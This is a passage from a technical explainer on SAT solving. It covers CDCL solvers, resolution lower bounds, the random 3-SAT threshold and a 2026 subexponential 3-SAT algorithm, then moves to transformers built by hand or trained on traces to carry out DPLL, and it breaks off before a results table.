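A learned clause usually has more than one literal, and then the solver jumps back only part of the way. Here is a formula adapted from Vanhove (2024), in *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning and its application to classical planning*:

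```
c1  (¬a ∨ b)            c4  (¬d ∨ ¬f ∨ g)
c2  (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d)       c5  (¬f ∨ h)
c3  (e ∨ f)             c6  (¬g ∨ ¬h)
```

The solver guesses a, which forces b, and then c, which forces d. It guesses e at level 3, which forces nothing, and f at level 4, which forces g and h and makes c6 false. Resolving c6 with c5 and then c4 gives (¬d ∨ ¬f). Because f was set at level 4 and d at level 2, the solver returns to level 2, keeping a, b, c and d but discarding e. There the new clause forces f to be false, c3 forces e to be true, and the search soon finds a solution. DPLL would have kept its guess of e and changed only f. On this formula that works just as well, but on a longer run the solver can use (¬d ∨ ¬f) again in any branch where d or f is true.

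Learned clauses never remove a solution, because each one follows logically from the formula. Vanhove also proves that a basic version of the algorithm terminates, because the solver never learns the same clause twice and there are at most 3ⁿ clauses over n variables. Each variable can appear in a clause plain, negated or not at all.

Solvers cannot keep every learned clause, because each one slows propagation. MiniSat gives each learned clause an activity score, which rises when the clause is used in conflict analysis. When the number of learned clauses reaches a limit, MiniSat deletes about half of them, starting with the least active, but keeps any clause that forced a value currently on the trail. It raises this limit as it runs.

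### Choosing guesses and starting over

Older DPLL solvers chose the guess that would simplify the formula most. Satz, one of the best, ran unit propagation on each promising variable and compared the resulting formulas. This approach did not carry over to clause learning. João Marques-Silva tested several of the older rules in GRASP, a clause-learning solver he had co-written, and found that none was clearly best and that choosing at random was almost as good.

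Chaff introduced an effective rule for choosing which variable to guess next, based on recent conflicts. In MiniSat's version, each variable has an activity score that goes up whenever the variable appears in a newly learned clause. After each conflict, the solver multiplies all the scores by a constant below 1, so older conflicts gradually lose weight. With a constant of 0.95, for example, a conflict's contribution halves after about 14 more conflicts. For its next guess, the solver picks the unset variable with the highest score.

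MiniSat adds a larger amount to the scores with each new conflict. This produces the same ranking as multiplying every score after every conflict, but it is faster because MiniSat rescales the scores only when they approach the largest number the computer can represent. The rule tends to keep the search among variables that were recently involved in the same conflicts. In the running formula, the first conflict raises the score of x₁ but not x₅.

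A solver can still get stuck after a few poor early guesses. Mitchell describes formulas that differ only in the order of their clauses or the names of their variables, yet take very different times to solve. Restarts reduce this variation. The solver periodically discards every guess and begins again from level 0, but keeps its learned clauses and activity scores, so the new search usually takes a different path. BerkMin restarted after every 550 conflicts and another solver, siege, after every 16,000. MiniSat restarts less often as the run goes on.

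The proof that the solver terminates no longer holds when it both restarts and deletes learned clauses, because it could repeat the same search forever. Steadily lengthening the intervals between restarts restores the guarantee, since some interval is eventually long enough to finish the search. Mitchell doubts that the guarantee matters in practice, because any run that depended on it would already have taken too long to be useful.

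These techniques work very well on formulas from industry. At the 2023 SAT Competition, Vanhove reports, 49 solvers ran on 400 benchmark formulas, some with millions of variables, and had 5,000 seconds for each. The winner solved 284, and the solvers together solved 346. Nobody has fully explained why the techniques do so well on industrial formulas. One proposal is that these formulas have a community structure, meaning that their variables fall into clusters with many clauses inside each cluster and few between clusters. Formulas with a clearer structure tend to take less time, but some of them are still hard.

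### Search as a resolution proof

The conflict analysis above uses only resolution steps. More generally, any run that finds a formula unsatisfiable can be read as a resolution proof. This makes it possible to show that some formulas are hard for both DPLL and clause learning, no matter how well the solver guesses.

A resolution refutation is a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause. Each entry is either a clause of the formula or the result of resolving two earlier entries. The empty clause has no literals and can never be true, so deriving it proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. In the running formula, the first conflict gave (¬x₁), and the second gives (x₁) in the same way. Resolving C8 with C3 on x₄ produces (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), resolving that with C6 produces (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃), and resolving that with C5 leaves (x₁). Resolving (x₁) with (¬x₁) yields the empty clause, so the refutation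 takes seven resolution steps, including those from the first conflict.

The same translation works for any DPLL run that ends in "unsatisfiable". As Mitchell explains, you can label each dead end with a clause that is false there and then work back towards the first guess. Where the search tried both values of a variable, resolving the two branches' clauses on that variable gives the label for the point where the branches split. If one of the clauses does not contain the variable, that clause becomes the label. The label at the first guess is always the empty clause. Unit propagation can be treated as a guess whose other branch fails at once.

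In a proof that comes from DPLL, each derived clause is used only once, so the proof has the shape of a tree. In the example with four dead ends, DPLL refutes x₁ while x₅ is true, then repeats the work while x₅ is false. A solver with clause learning keeps (¬x₁) and can reuse it any number of times. When Mitchell wrote, it was an open question whether clause learning could match every short resolution proof. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche later proved that it can, provided the solver restarts often and makes ideal guesses, which no practical solver can guarantee.

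However, if every resolution refutation of a formula is long, every DPLL or clause-learning run on it is long too.

### Four pigeons and three holes

The standard example of such a formula encodes the impossible task of placing four pigeons in three holes with no two sharing a hole. The variable pᵢⱼ means that pigeon i sits in hole j, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 variables. Four clauses such as (p₁₁ ∨ p₁₂ ∨ p₁₃), one per pigeon, require each pigeon to have a hole. For every hole and every pair of pigeons, a clause such as (¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₂₁) forbids sharing. Four pigeons form six pairs, so the three holes need 18 of these clauses, for 22 in total.

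Suppose DPLL places four pigeons in three holes, one pigeon at a time. If pigeon 1 is in hole 1 and pigeon 2 is in hole 2, propagation sends pigeons 3 and 4 to hole 3 and finds a conflict. If pigeon 2 is in hole 3 instead, propagation sends them both to hole 2, which is also a conflict. Pigeon 1 has three possible holes, and each leads to two dead ends, for a total of six. With n holes and n + 1 pigeons, the same order of guesses leads to n! dead ends, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n.

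| Holes | Variables | Clauses | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 6 |
| 6 | 42 | 133 | 720 |
| 10 | 110 | 561 | 3,628,800 |
| 15 | 240 | 1,816 | about 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 420 | 4,221 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million dead ends a second, the last row would take about 77,000 years, although the formula is tiny by industrial standards.

Reusing clauses helps because the pigeons still without a hole are affected only by which holes are taken, not by the order in which earlier pigeons took them. A proof that exploits this needs a number of steps that grows roughly like 2ⁿ, far below n! but still exponential. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution cannot avoid exponential growth here. For some constant c greater than 1 and all large enough n, every resolution refutation of the formula with n holes has at least cⁿ steps. This holds for every order of guesses, every restart policy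 and every choice of which clauses to keep. In the course behind the University of Washington's *CDCL* notes, students watch solvers handle realistic problems and then get stuck on pigeonhole formulas.

A person can see by counting that four pigeons do not fit into three holes. Clauses are poorly suited to counting, since a single clause can rule out one combination of values but cannot state that at most three pigeons have holes. The argument is short in a system that works with sums. Each pigeon contributes at least 1 to the number of occupied places, so the total is at least 4, but each hole contributes at most 1, so the total is at most 3. Mitchell lists finding a stronger proof system that fits into clause learning without slowing it down too much as an open problem, and he considers clause learning more flexible in this respect than DPLL.

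### Random formulas and the threshold near 4.27

Pigeonhole formulas are hard by design, but formulas made at random can be hard too. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2. The difficulty of these formulas depends mostly on the clause density, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables.

Search is easy at low density, hardest near the density at which most formulas stop having a solution, and easier again above it. Zhan (2026), in *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT*, explains this pattern for depth-first search by the assignments that clauses rule out. Each clause excludes an eighth of all assignments. When few are excluded, almost any path leads to a solution, and when nearly all are excluded, a wrong path soon reaches a contradiction.

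Denser formulas lead the search to contradictions sooner because a guess shortens more clauses. With density d, each variable appears in 3d clauses on average. The first guess makes the variable's literal false in about half of them, which shortens about 1.5d clauses to two literals. That is 3 clauses at density 2, about 6 at density 4.27, and 15 at density 10, where the next few guesses are much more likely to start a chain of forced values.

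Random formulas are only relatively easy at high density. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed density in the unsatisfiable range, almost all large random formulas require exponentially long resolution refutations. Raising the density makes the exponent smaller, but DPLL and clause learning still take exponential time as the number of variables grows. Mitchell also notes that clause-learning solvers are not the best choice for random formulas. Vanhove looked for data to support this common claim, but the only useful evidence was that such solvers rarely entered the competition's random tracks.

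Methods from statistical physics predict that the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable happens at a density of about 4.267. The change is gradual in small formulas, but Ehud Friedgut proved that it becomes sharp as the number of variables grows, meaning that the range of densities over which the probability of a solution drops from near 1 to near 0 shrinks towards zero. His theorem doesn't show that the location of the drop settles at a fixed density, and this is still unproved for 3-SAT.

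Counting solutions gives the simplest upper bound on the density at which random formulas stop having solutions. A random clause is true under a given assignment with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and dn clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(dn) solutions on average. Above d ≈ 5.19 this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost all large formulas have no solution. The actual change comes at a lower density because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. At density 4.4 the average is about 1.11ⁿ, even though almost all large formulas have no solution.

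Better arguments lowered the bound to 4.4898, and in October 2026 Vorobyev's *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* brought it almost to the predicted value. The proof concerns the smallest number of clauses an assignment can violate, which is zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Vorobyev gradually replaces the clauses with constraints on single variables, for which the calculation is manageable, and compares the two systems at each step.

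At density 4.268, this comparison implies that the minimum number of violated clauses grows on average in proportion to n. Changing a single clause changes that number by at most one, so it is rarely far from its average, and the probability that it is zero is at most a constant divided by n. Vorobyev checked the final inequality in exact fractions and the whole argument in the proof assistant Lean. The best lower bound, 3.52, is still well below the prediction.

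Density only describes typical formulas. Eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each pattern of negations, make a formula unsatisfiable however many other variables it has. At the other extreme, Zhan calculates that a satisfiable formula with n variables can have (7/6)n(n − 1)(n − 2) different clauses. For 20 variables that is 7,980 clauses, or 399 per variable.

### A faster algorithm that solvers cannot use

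Results like Haken's apply to particular methods of proof, while the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, covers all algorithms. The hypothesis is that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on some formulas with n variables. The constant could be very small, so an algorithm that took time 2^(n/1000) would not refute ETH. An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than n would.

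Besides OpenAI, Anthropic also announced such an algorithm in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core of its version on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both algorithms do more than decide satisfiability, because they count the solutions. Both companies also produced Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm on formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed number of literals per clause:

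```
(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))
```

The letter O hides constant factors. The first part is a fixed power of the formula's size and hardly matters. In the second part, the n in the exponent is multiplied by log log n / √(log n), which tends to zero as n grows. This is enough to refute the hypothesis. The result also refutes a stronger version, that with enough literals per clause no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

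The multiplier shrinks extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) traces this to the algorithm's recursion, in which each further level squares the size of the structure it handles but lowers the exponent only by a constant factor. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the hidden constant, the multiplier is still 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ variables and reaches 0.1 only at around 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

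The hidden constants make matters worse. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That threshold applies to the version that achieves the bound above. For the simpler version in the paper's main text, the threshold is 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables. The crossover study improved Anthropic's algorithm and estimated, from only the largest terms in the running time, that no algorithm of the same general design gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who had followed discussions about whether some version could help in practice, predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it "will never beat" clause learning.

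The refutation removes the assumption behind hundreds of theoretical results about how hard other problems are, but many of them survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) rebuild them on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They show that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms do not come close to that speed, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

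The lower bounds for resolution need no such revision, because Haken, and Chvátal and Szemerédi, proved them without assuming anything about the difficulty of SAT. Pigeonhole formulas and large random formulas are therefore as hard for DPLL and clause learning as before. The new algorithms must work in a way that resolution cannot simulate efficiently, because they take less than exponential time on large random formulas above the threshold, while almost all of those formulas have only exponentially long resolution refutations.

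## A transformer built by hand to run DPLL

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) set a transformer's weights directly, instead of training it, to show that a transformer can carry out DPLL. Their network handles 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three literals. It reads a formula in DIMACS notation and writes out a DPLL run as its chain of thought, ending with whether the formula is satisfiable. They worked out what each layer should compute and wrote a compiler to turn that description into weights.

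### Clauses and assignments as vectors

For a formula with p variables, the network represents each clause as a list of 2p numbers. The first p entries stand for the positive literals and the last p for their negations. An entry is 1 if the clause contains that literal and 0 if not. A partial assignment has the same layout, with a 1 for every literal that is currently true.

The network computes another vector from the assignment, with a 1 for every literal that is true or unset. The entry for x₂, for example, is 1 minus the assignment's entry for ¬x₂. The dot product of this vector and a clause's vector is the number of literals in the clause that are not false.

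The running formula has five variables, so its vectors have ten entries. Here is clause C1, (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), after x₁ becomes true:

```
                    x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ x₅   ¬x₁ ¬x₂ ¬x₃ ¬x₄ ¬x₅
assignment           1  0  0  0  0    0   0   0   0   0
not yet false        1  1  1  1  1    0   1   1   1   1
clause C1            0  1  0  0  0    1   0   0   0   0
product              0  1  0  0  0    0   0   0   0   0    sum: 1
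```

C1 has one live literal, so that literal must be true. To find it, the network takes C1's vector and removes every variable that already has a value. C1 contains ¬x₁ and x₂, and x₁ has a value, so x₂ remains.

The same count for all eight clauses reproduces the first branch of the earlier run:

| True so far | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 | C8 | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
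| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | x₂ |
| x₁ x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | x₃ |
| x₁ x₂ x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | x₄ or ¬x₄ |
| x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | backtrack |

A count of 0 means the clause is in conflict. A count of 1 means the clause either forces its last live literal to be true or is already satisfied by it. C1 still has a count of 1 in the second row because x₂ is true. Removing the assigned variables stops the network from deriving x₂ again.

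Multiplying a clause by the assignment gives the number of true literals in the clause. The assignment satisfies the formula when this number is at least 1 for every clause.

### Checking every clause in one pass

Each token of the formula starts as a vector with a single 1. The token -1, for example, has its 1 at the position for ¬x₁. At the 0 that closes a clause, the network averages the vectors of all the tokens since the previous separator, then multiplies by the number of tokens to get their sum, which is the clause's vector. The network computes the current assignment with the same operation at the newest token of the chain of thought.

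The construction uses an idealised form of attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions. Attention from the newest token gives each clause a score equal to the negative of its number of live literals, so the clauses with the fewest live literals score highest. The first input token has a fixed score that serves as a threshold.

To detect conflicts, Pan and colleagues set the threshold at −0.5. A clause with no live literals scores 0, which is above the threshold, while a clause with one or more scores −1 or less, which is below it. The clauses have the value 1 and the opening token has the value 0, so the result is 1 exactly when some clause is false. A similar head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) counts true literals to test whether the formula is satisfied.

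For unit propagation the threshold is −1.5, so the head selects clauses with one live literal over clauses with two or three. It returns the average of the selected clauses' vectors. In the second row of the table this is the average of C1 and C2, in which x₃ has the value ½. The network multiplies the average by the total number of clauses, which raises every literal in it to at least 1. It then reduces larger values to 1 and removes the assigned variables, which leaves x₃. If there is a conflict, the head's output is meaningless, but the network backtracks and ignores it.

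The network performs all three tests in the fifth of its seven layers, however many clauses the formula has. MiniSat uses watched literals to avoid visiting clauses, but the network visits every clause for each token it writes. This adds arithmetic but does not lengthen the chain of thought.

### Choosing the next token

On the running formula, the chain of thought looks like this, with the network's special tokens written out as words:

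```
guess 1  2  3  4  backtrack  -1  3  2  4  5  satisfiable
```

This is twelve tokens, because the guess mark is a separate token. When the network guesses, it favours literals that are common in the open clauses, and x₁ occurs four times, more than any other literal. The network has no pure-literal rule, so x₅ comes last.

To undo a guess without erasing anything, the network starts a fresh attempt. Only the tokens after the latest backtrack token count as the current assignment. After backtracking, the network copies out the previous attempt as far as the last guess, then writes the opposite literal in place of the guess mark. If it had guessed x₃ before x₁, the chain of thought would begin:

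```
guess 3  guess 1  2  4  backtrack  guess 3  -1  2  4
```

Values from the failed attempt stay in the text, but the network never has to determine which value of x₁ is current, because each attempt mentions x₁ at most once.

The network chooses each token by the first of these rules that applies:

1. If every clause is true, write "satisfiable".
2. If a clause is false and the current attempt contains no guess, write "unsatisfiable".
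3. If a clause is false, write the backtrack token, unless it was the last token.
4. If copying has reached the last guess of the previous attempt, write the opposite literal.
5. If copying is unfinished, copy the next token.
6. If some literal is forced, write it.
7. If the last token was not the guess mark, write the guess mark.
8. Write a literal of an unset variable.

Each rule that applies raises the score of its token, and rules higher on the list raise their tokens' scores by more. The model outputs the token with the highest score.

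To prove the network correct, Pan and colleagues show that the tokens it writes always combine into legal moves in the abstract DPLL of Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, which is known to reach the right verdict. They only outline the argument that the seven layers compute what the rules need, and the preprint's appendix contains mistakes. Its sample trace marks a reversed literal as a guess, which rule 4 would not do and which could make a search run forever. Its formula for the scores ranks the backtrack token above "unsatisfiable", so a network built from that formula could never answer "unsatisfiable". The program in the appendix ranks them correctly. The tests of the program are therefore an important part of the evidence.

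### The theorem and the tests

The theorem is that for any number of variables p and clauses c, some transformer with 7 layers, 5 heads per layer and a number of parameters that grows like p² decides every 3-SAT formula of up to that size. It needs at most p · 2^(p+1) tokens of chain of thought, which allows for trying all 2^p assignments with up to 2p tokens each, one per literal and one per guess mark. The bound does not depend on the number of clauses because the transformer takes all of them into account when it produces each token. If the search backtracks T times, the chain has at most (2p + 1)(T + 1) tokens.

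The compiler, PARAT, takes a Python program of array operations. It turns operations that combine information from different positions into attention heads, and the others into parts of the layers that process each position separately. The DPLL program is about 200 lines long. Pan and colleagues compiled it for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses and tested it on formulas with 4 to 20 variables. They kept the clause density between 4.1 and 4.4, near the threshold, so that a network could not predict the verdict from the density alone.

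The network was tested on three datasets of 2,000 formulas for each number of variables. The first contained ordinary random formulas, and the second contained formulas in which some literals were more common than others. The third contained pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, one satisfiable and one not, like the two versions of the running formula. The network classified all 102,000 formulas in the 51 datasets correctly.

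No chain of thought in these tests was longer than 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens. At p = 20 the two bounds are far apart:

| Bound | Formula | Tokens at p = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | p · 2^(p+1) | 41,943,040 |
| Observed | 8p · 2^(0.08p) | about 485 |

Propagation cuts off most branches early, so the observed bound is about 86,000 times smaller. That bound is only a curve drawn above the measurements, and it also grows exponentially. If it held at 100 variables, it would allow about 205,000 tokens. Some exponential growth is unavoidable on large random formulas, because the chain of thought is a DPLL run and Chvátal and Szemerédi's lower bound applies to it however well the network guesses.

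### What a chain of thought adds

The network writes one token for each value it sets. General results on transformers explain why it could not write the verdict without these intermediate tokens, and why one token per value is relatively few.

Most of these results compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known. Suppose a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numbers have roughly log n bits for an input of n tokens. Without a chain of thought, it can compute only what fixed-depth circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates can compute. This class is called TC⁰, and a chain of thought that grows only like log n does not take the transformer beyond it. If the chain's length can be any fixed power of n, the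 transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. With no limit on the chain, it can carry out any computation.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a set of Horn clauses is satisfiable. A Horn clause has at most one literal without a negation, and unit propagation alone is enough to decide the question. The problem is among the hardest in P, so no transformer can solve it in a single pass unless TC⁰ contains all of P, which nobody has ruled out but few theorists expect. A fixed transformer therefore very probably cannot finish a long propagation in one pass, even with no guessing involved. It can check all the clauses at once, but when each forced value depends on the one before, it has to derive the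 values one after another.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) turns this into a limit on accuracy. For any task, a transformer without a chain of thought can do no better than the best shallow circuit, however it is trained. To exceed this limit, it needs a chain of thought with steps that build on one another, and the number of those steps must grow with the input. In an experiment, small transformers learned to multiply sequences of elements from a finite group. They were always right at every length when they used a chain of thought, but their accuracy fell to chance without it.

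Lower bounds on the length of the chain are rarer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of them. It covers transformers with an idealised form of attention that selects only the highest-scoring positions. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), such a transformer needs a number of steps at least proportional to the input length even to multiply two numbers or to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

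3-SAT is NP-complete, so a chain of thought of polynomial length could decide it only if P equals NP. The results for unlimited chains already implied that some transformer can decide 3-SAT, because a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time. But those constructions write at least one token for every move of the machine. The largest formulas in the tests have 352 tokens, so imitating a machine that reads the formula once for each of 485 steps would take about 170,000 tokens. Pan and colleagues' network does the equivalent of one full reading of the formula for every token it writes.

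Later work has made such simulations more efficient for algorithms in general. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) use a transformer to imitate a computer that can reach any memory cell in one step. A program of t steps on an input of length n takes on the order of t · log²(n + t) tokens, compared with as many as t² if a Turing machine is simulated instead. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes a transformer that runs compiled C programs for millions of steps. Both constructions can run any program, but each step executes only one instruction, while the DPLL network completes a whole round of clause checks with one token.

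### Softmax and rounding

The proof assumes at first that attention can select the highest-scoring positions exactly. Real attention uses softmax, which gives every position some weight, in proportion to e raised to its score. Multiplying all the scores by a large number β makes the highest score dominate. Pan and colleagues call β the exactness parameter and set it to 20 in their main tests.

The conflict test shows why β matters. Suppose each of 88 clauses has exactly one live literal, so there is no conflict. The opening token's threshold score of −0.5 is higher than the clauses' −1. At β = 10 the opening token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of each clause, but the 88 clauses together still get more than a third of the total. At β = 20 the factor is about 22,000, and their share drops to 0.4 per cent.

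Pan and colleagues varied β on the datasets of paired formulas. All verdicts were correct when β was 17.5 or higher. At lower values the network made mistakes, more of them on formulas with more variables. The β required for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. But the chain of thought can be exponentially long in p, so this logarithm can grow in proportion to p.

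Numerical precision also limits how long a run can be. The network encodes each position as its plain number and tests whether positions i and j are equal by computing −(i − j)² from stored squares. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, the square of 4,096. The test inputs and chains together came to fewer than 900 tokens, so the squares were exact. A run near the proved bound of 42 million tokens would need more precise numbers, which the theorem allows for by letting the number of bits per weight grow in proportion to p.

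Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, found similar problems in earlier simulations of Turing machines. In those constructions, the gaps between attention scores shrink as the text gets longer, so softmax would need ever larger weights, and rounding can break the simulations at short lengths even with 32-bit numbers. They designed a network whose internal values are only −1, 0 and 1 and whose attention scores stay well apart, but its depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the length of the run. By their calculation, a common 16-bit format is enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

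### One network for each size

The theorem provides a different network for each size of formula. The vectors have 2p entries for the literals, so a network compiled for 20 variables cannot represent a twenty-first. The maximum number of clauses is also built into the weights, as the factor that scales up the average in unit propagation. Computer scientists call this a non-uniform result, as do Pan and colleagues in their abstract.

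This theorem is informative because the network is small and one short program generates the weights for every size. Without a limit on network size, a non-uniform result can be trivial, since there are only finitely many formulas of a fixed size and a big enough network could store each one with its verdict. By Pan and colleagues' count, there are more than 10⁵⁶ 3-SAT formulas with six variables, while the number of parameters grows only like p².

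Some of the general results provide a single network for inputs of every length. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that such networks can carry out any computation with ordinary softmax attention, which had been an open problem. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the number of tokens in their construction grows exponentially with the running time of the machine it simulates. Li and colleagues avoid this slowdown with one network for all lengths, but they have to change the architecture by adding a recurrent layer or letting the model reason in vectors instead of tokens.

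The DPLL network also differs from the transformers that companies train because it encodes positions as plain numbers and leaves out the normalisation steps between layers. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026), which proves that transformers can implement several search strategies, assumes even more, including exact selection and layers that may apply any function to each token. Such results show that some transformer could do this kind of search, but not that a particular language model has suitable weights or could acquire them.

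Training adjusts weights in many small steps that reduce errors on examples, and the construction gives no reason to expect this process to reach the same solution. Brösamle and Eckstein state that a transformer's ability to represent a solution does not generally mean it can learn that solution. Transformers are hard to train even on some simple tasks covered by the paper's theorems.

Brösamle and Eckstein also tested how well their theory predicts the abilities of trained models, by teaching small transformers to imitate depth-first search on Sudoku puzzles. Models that regularly replaced their chain of thought with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with one continuous chain failed beyond a certain length. Larger models handled longer chains, as the theorem suggests. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the remedy that earlier theory suggests,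 made almost no difference. Pan and colleagues also trained transformers on DPLL traces in the format of their hand-built network. These models did well on formulas of the sizes they had seen in training but poorly on larger ones.

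## Transformers trained on solver traces

To test whether training can produce weights that do the same job as those Pan and colleagues set by hand, researchers usually train a model to imitate a solver. They run a conventional solver on hundreds of thousands of random formulas, record each step, and train the model to predict each next token of these traces. Training ignores errors on the formula's own tokens, because the clauses of a random formula can't be predicted. The trained model then gets a new formula and has to write the whole trace itself.

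### Legal moves on familiar sizes

Pan and colleagues used the trace format of their hand-built network to train models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, both built like Meta's Llama models. They trained on six sets of 500,000 formulas, three with 6 to 10 variables per formula and three with 11 to 15. Each range had one set of ordinary random formulas, one of skewed formulas and one of paired formulas, the same three kinds they used to test the hand-built network.

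Each run received two grades. The first depends only on the verdict, and a run that fills the model's 850-token window without reaching one counts as wrong, so a failing model can score well below the 50% expected from guessing. For the second, full-trace correctness, a checker tests whether every token is a legal move in abstract DPLL. The model may guess any variable and derive forced values in any order, but one illegal move fails the whole trace.

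These are the results for 11 to 15 variables, with 10,000 test formulas per entry. The first number is verdict accuracy and the second is full-trace correctness, both in per cent.

| Test formulas | Trained on paired | Trained on random | Trained on skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 99.8 / 98.7 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 99.8 / 86.1 |
| Random | 99.1 / 98.6 | 99.8 / 98.0 | 99.6 / 91.7 |
| Skewed | 99.4 / 97.0 | 99.7 / 96.0 | 99.5 / 91.5 |

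With 6 to 10 variables, at least 99.88% of the verdicts were right, and between 89% and 99% of the traces were fully correct.

The two grades differ most in the top right entry, where the models made at least one illegal move in 14% of their traces but gave the wrong verdict on only 0.19% of the formulas. A complete trace with no illegal move always ends in the right verdict, so all the wrong verdicts came from the faulty traces, about one in 73 of them. Many illegal moves don't change the verdict. On the running formula, for example, an incomplete backtrack still led to the only solution. A high verdict score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the procedure.

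The kind of formula in the training set made little difference to the verdicts. Pan and colleagues contrast this with earlier transformers that answered logic puzzles in a single pass and failed on puzzles from a different distribution, even when the number of propositions stayed the same.

### Formulas larger than any in training

Pan and colleagues trained some models on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and others on formulas with 11 to 15. They tested both groups on the same formulas as the hand-built network, with 4 to 20 variables. In both groups, accuracy fell steeply once the number of variables exceeded the training range. The models lacked length generalisation, the ability to solve problems larger than those in training.

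Unfamiliar variable names cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues randomly renumbered the variables in the training formulas, so a model trained on ten variables had still seen every number up to 20. They consider the drop consistent with their theorem, in which the size of the network grows with the number of variables.

That can't be the whole explanation, because their hand-built network solved every test formula with up to 20 variables using seven layers, and the larger trained model has twelve. Weights that work for 20 variables therefore exist in a network of similar depth, although the trained models encode positions differently. Training on smaller formulas did not find such weights.

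One likely cause is formula length. In these datasets, a formula with 15 variables has at most 264 tokens, and one with 20 variables has at least 328. On the larger formulas, the model has to attend further back than it ever did in training and pick out the clauses it needs from a larger set.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) examines this effect on simpler tasks, in which a model follows a chain of given steps without guessing. On one task, it reports near-perfect accuracy on chains of 160 steps after training on chains of five. On a harder one, the trained model's attention to the relevant clause weakened as the chain grew, and accuracy dropped. It helped to have the model trained on chains of length 5 write solutions for chains of length 10, then retrain it on those solutions.

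Theory about search itself so far covers only favourable conditions. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies depth-first search on directed graphs, which, like DPLL, follows one branch to its end and then backtracks. On dense graphs with N nodes, the product of a one-layer transformer's heads, width and numerical precision must grow at least as fast as N². With two layers, growth like N log N is enough, because the first layer can identify which node led to which and the second can select between moving forward and going back. Training on step-by-step traces provably finds a two-layer solution of this kind, but the proof fixes the first layer in advance and assumes a symmetric set of training graphs.

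### Clause learning with a memory outside the text

Part of the difficulty in these experiments is that the model has to recover the current assignment from its own earlier text. Hyner, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, avoided this by giving transformers a scratchpad that a separate program maintains. They trained the transformers, which have 9.5 million parameters, to imitate a basic clause-learning solver. When the model writes a command to read the assignments, the program inserts the current values into the text. Other commands store new values, open a new decision level or undo levels after a conflict. The training loss excludes the inserted text, so the model learns when to request information but not to predict it.

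They also divided the solver's work into three procedures. One makes the decisions and backtracks, one does unit propagation, and one analyses conflicts to produce learned clauses. Each call to a procedure became a separate training example, which gave 1.2 million examples from formulas with 5 to 15 variables. They trained one specialised model for each procedure and a mixed model for all three. The test formulas had either 5 to 15 variables or 16 to 25.

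The strictest score was exact match, the share of 512 test traces in which every token agreed with the solver's trace:

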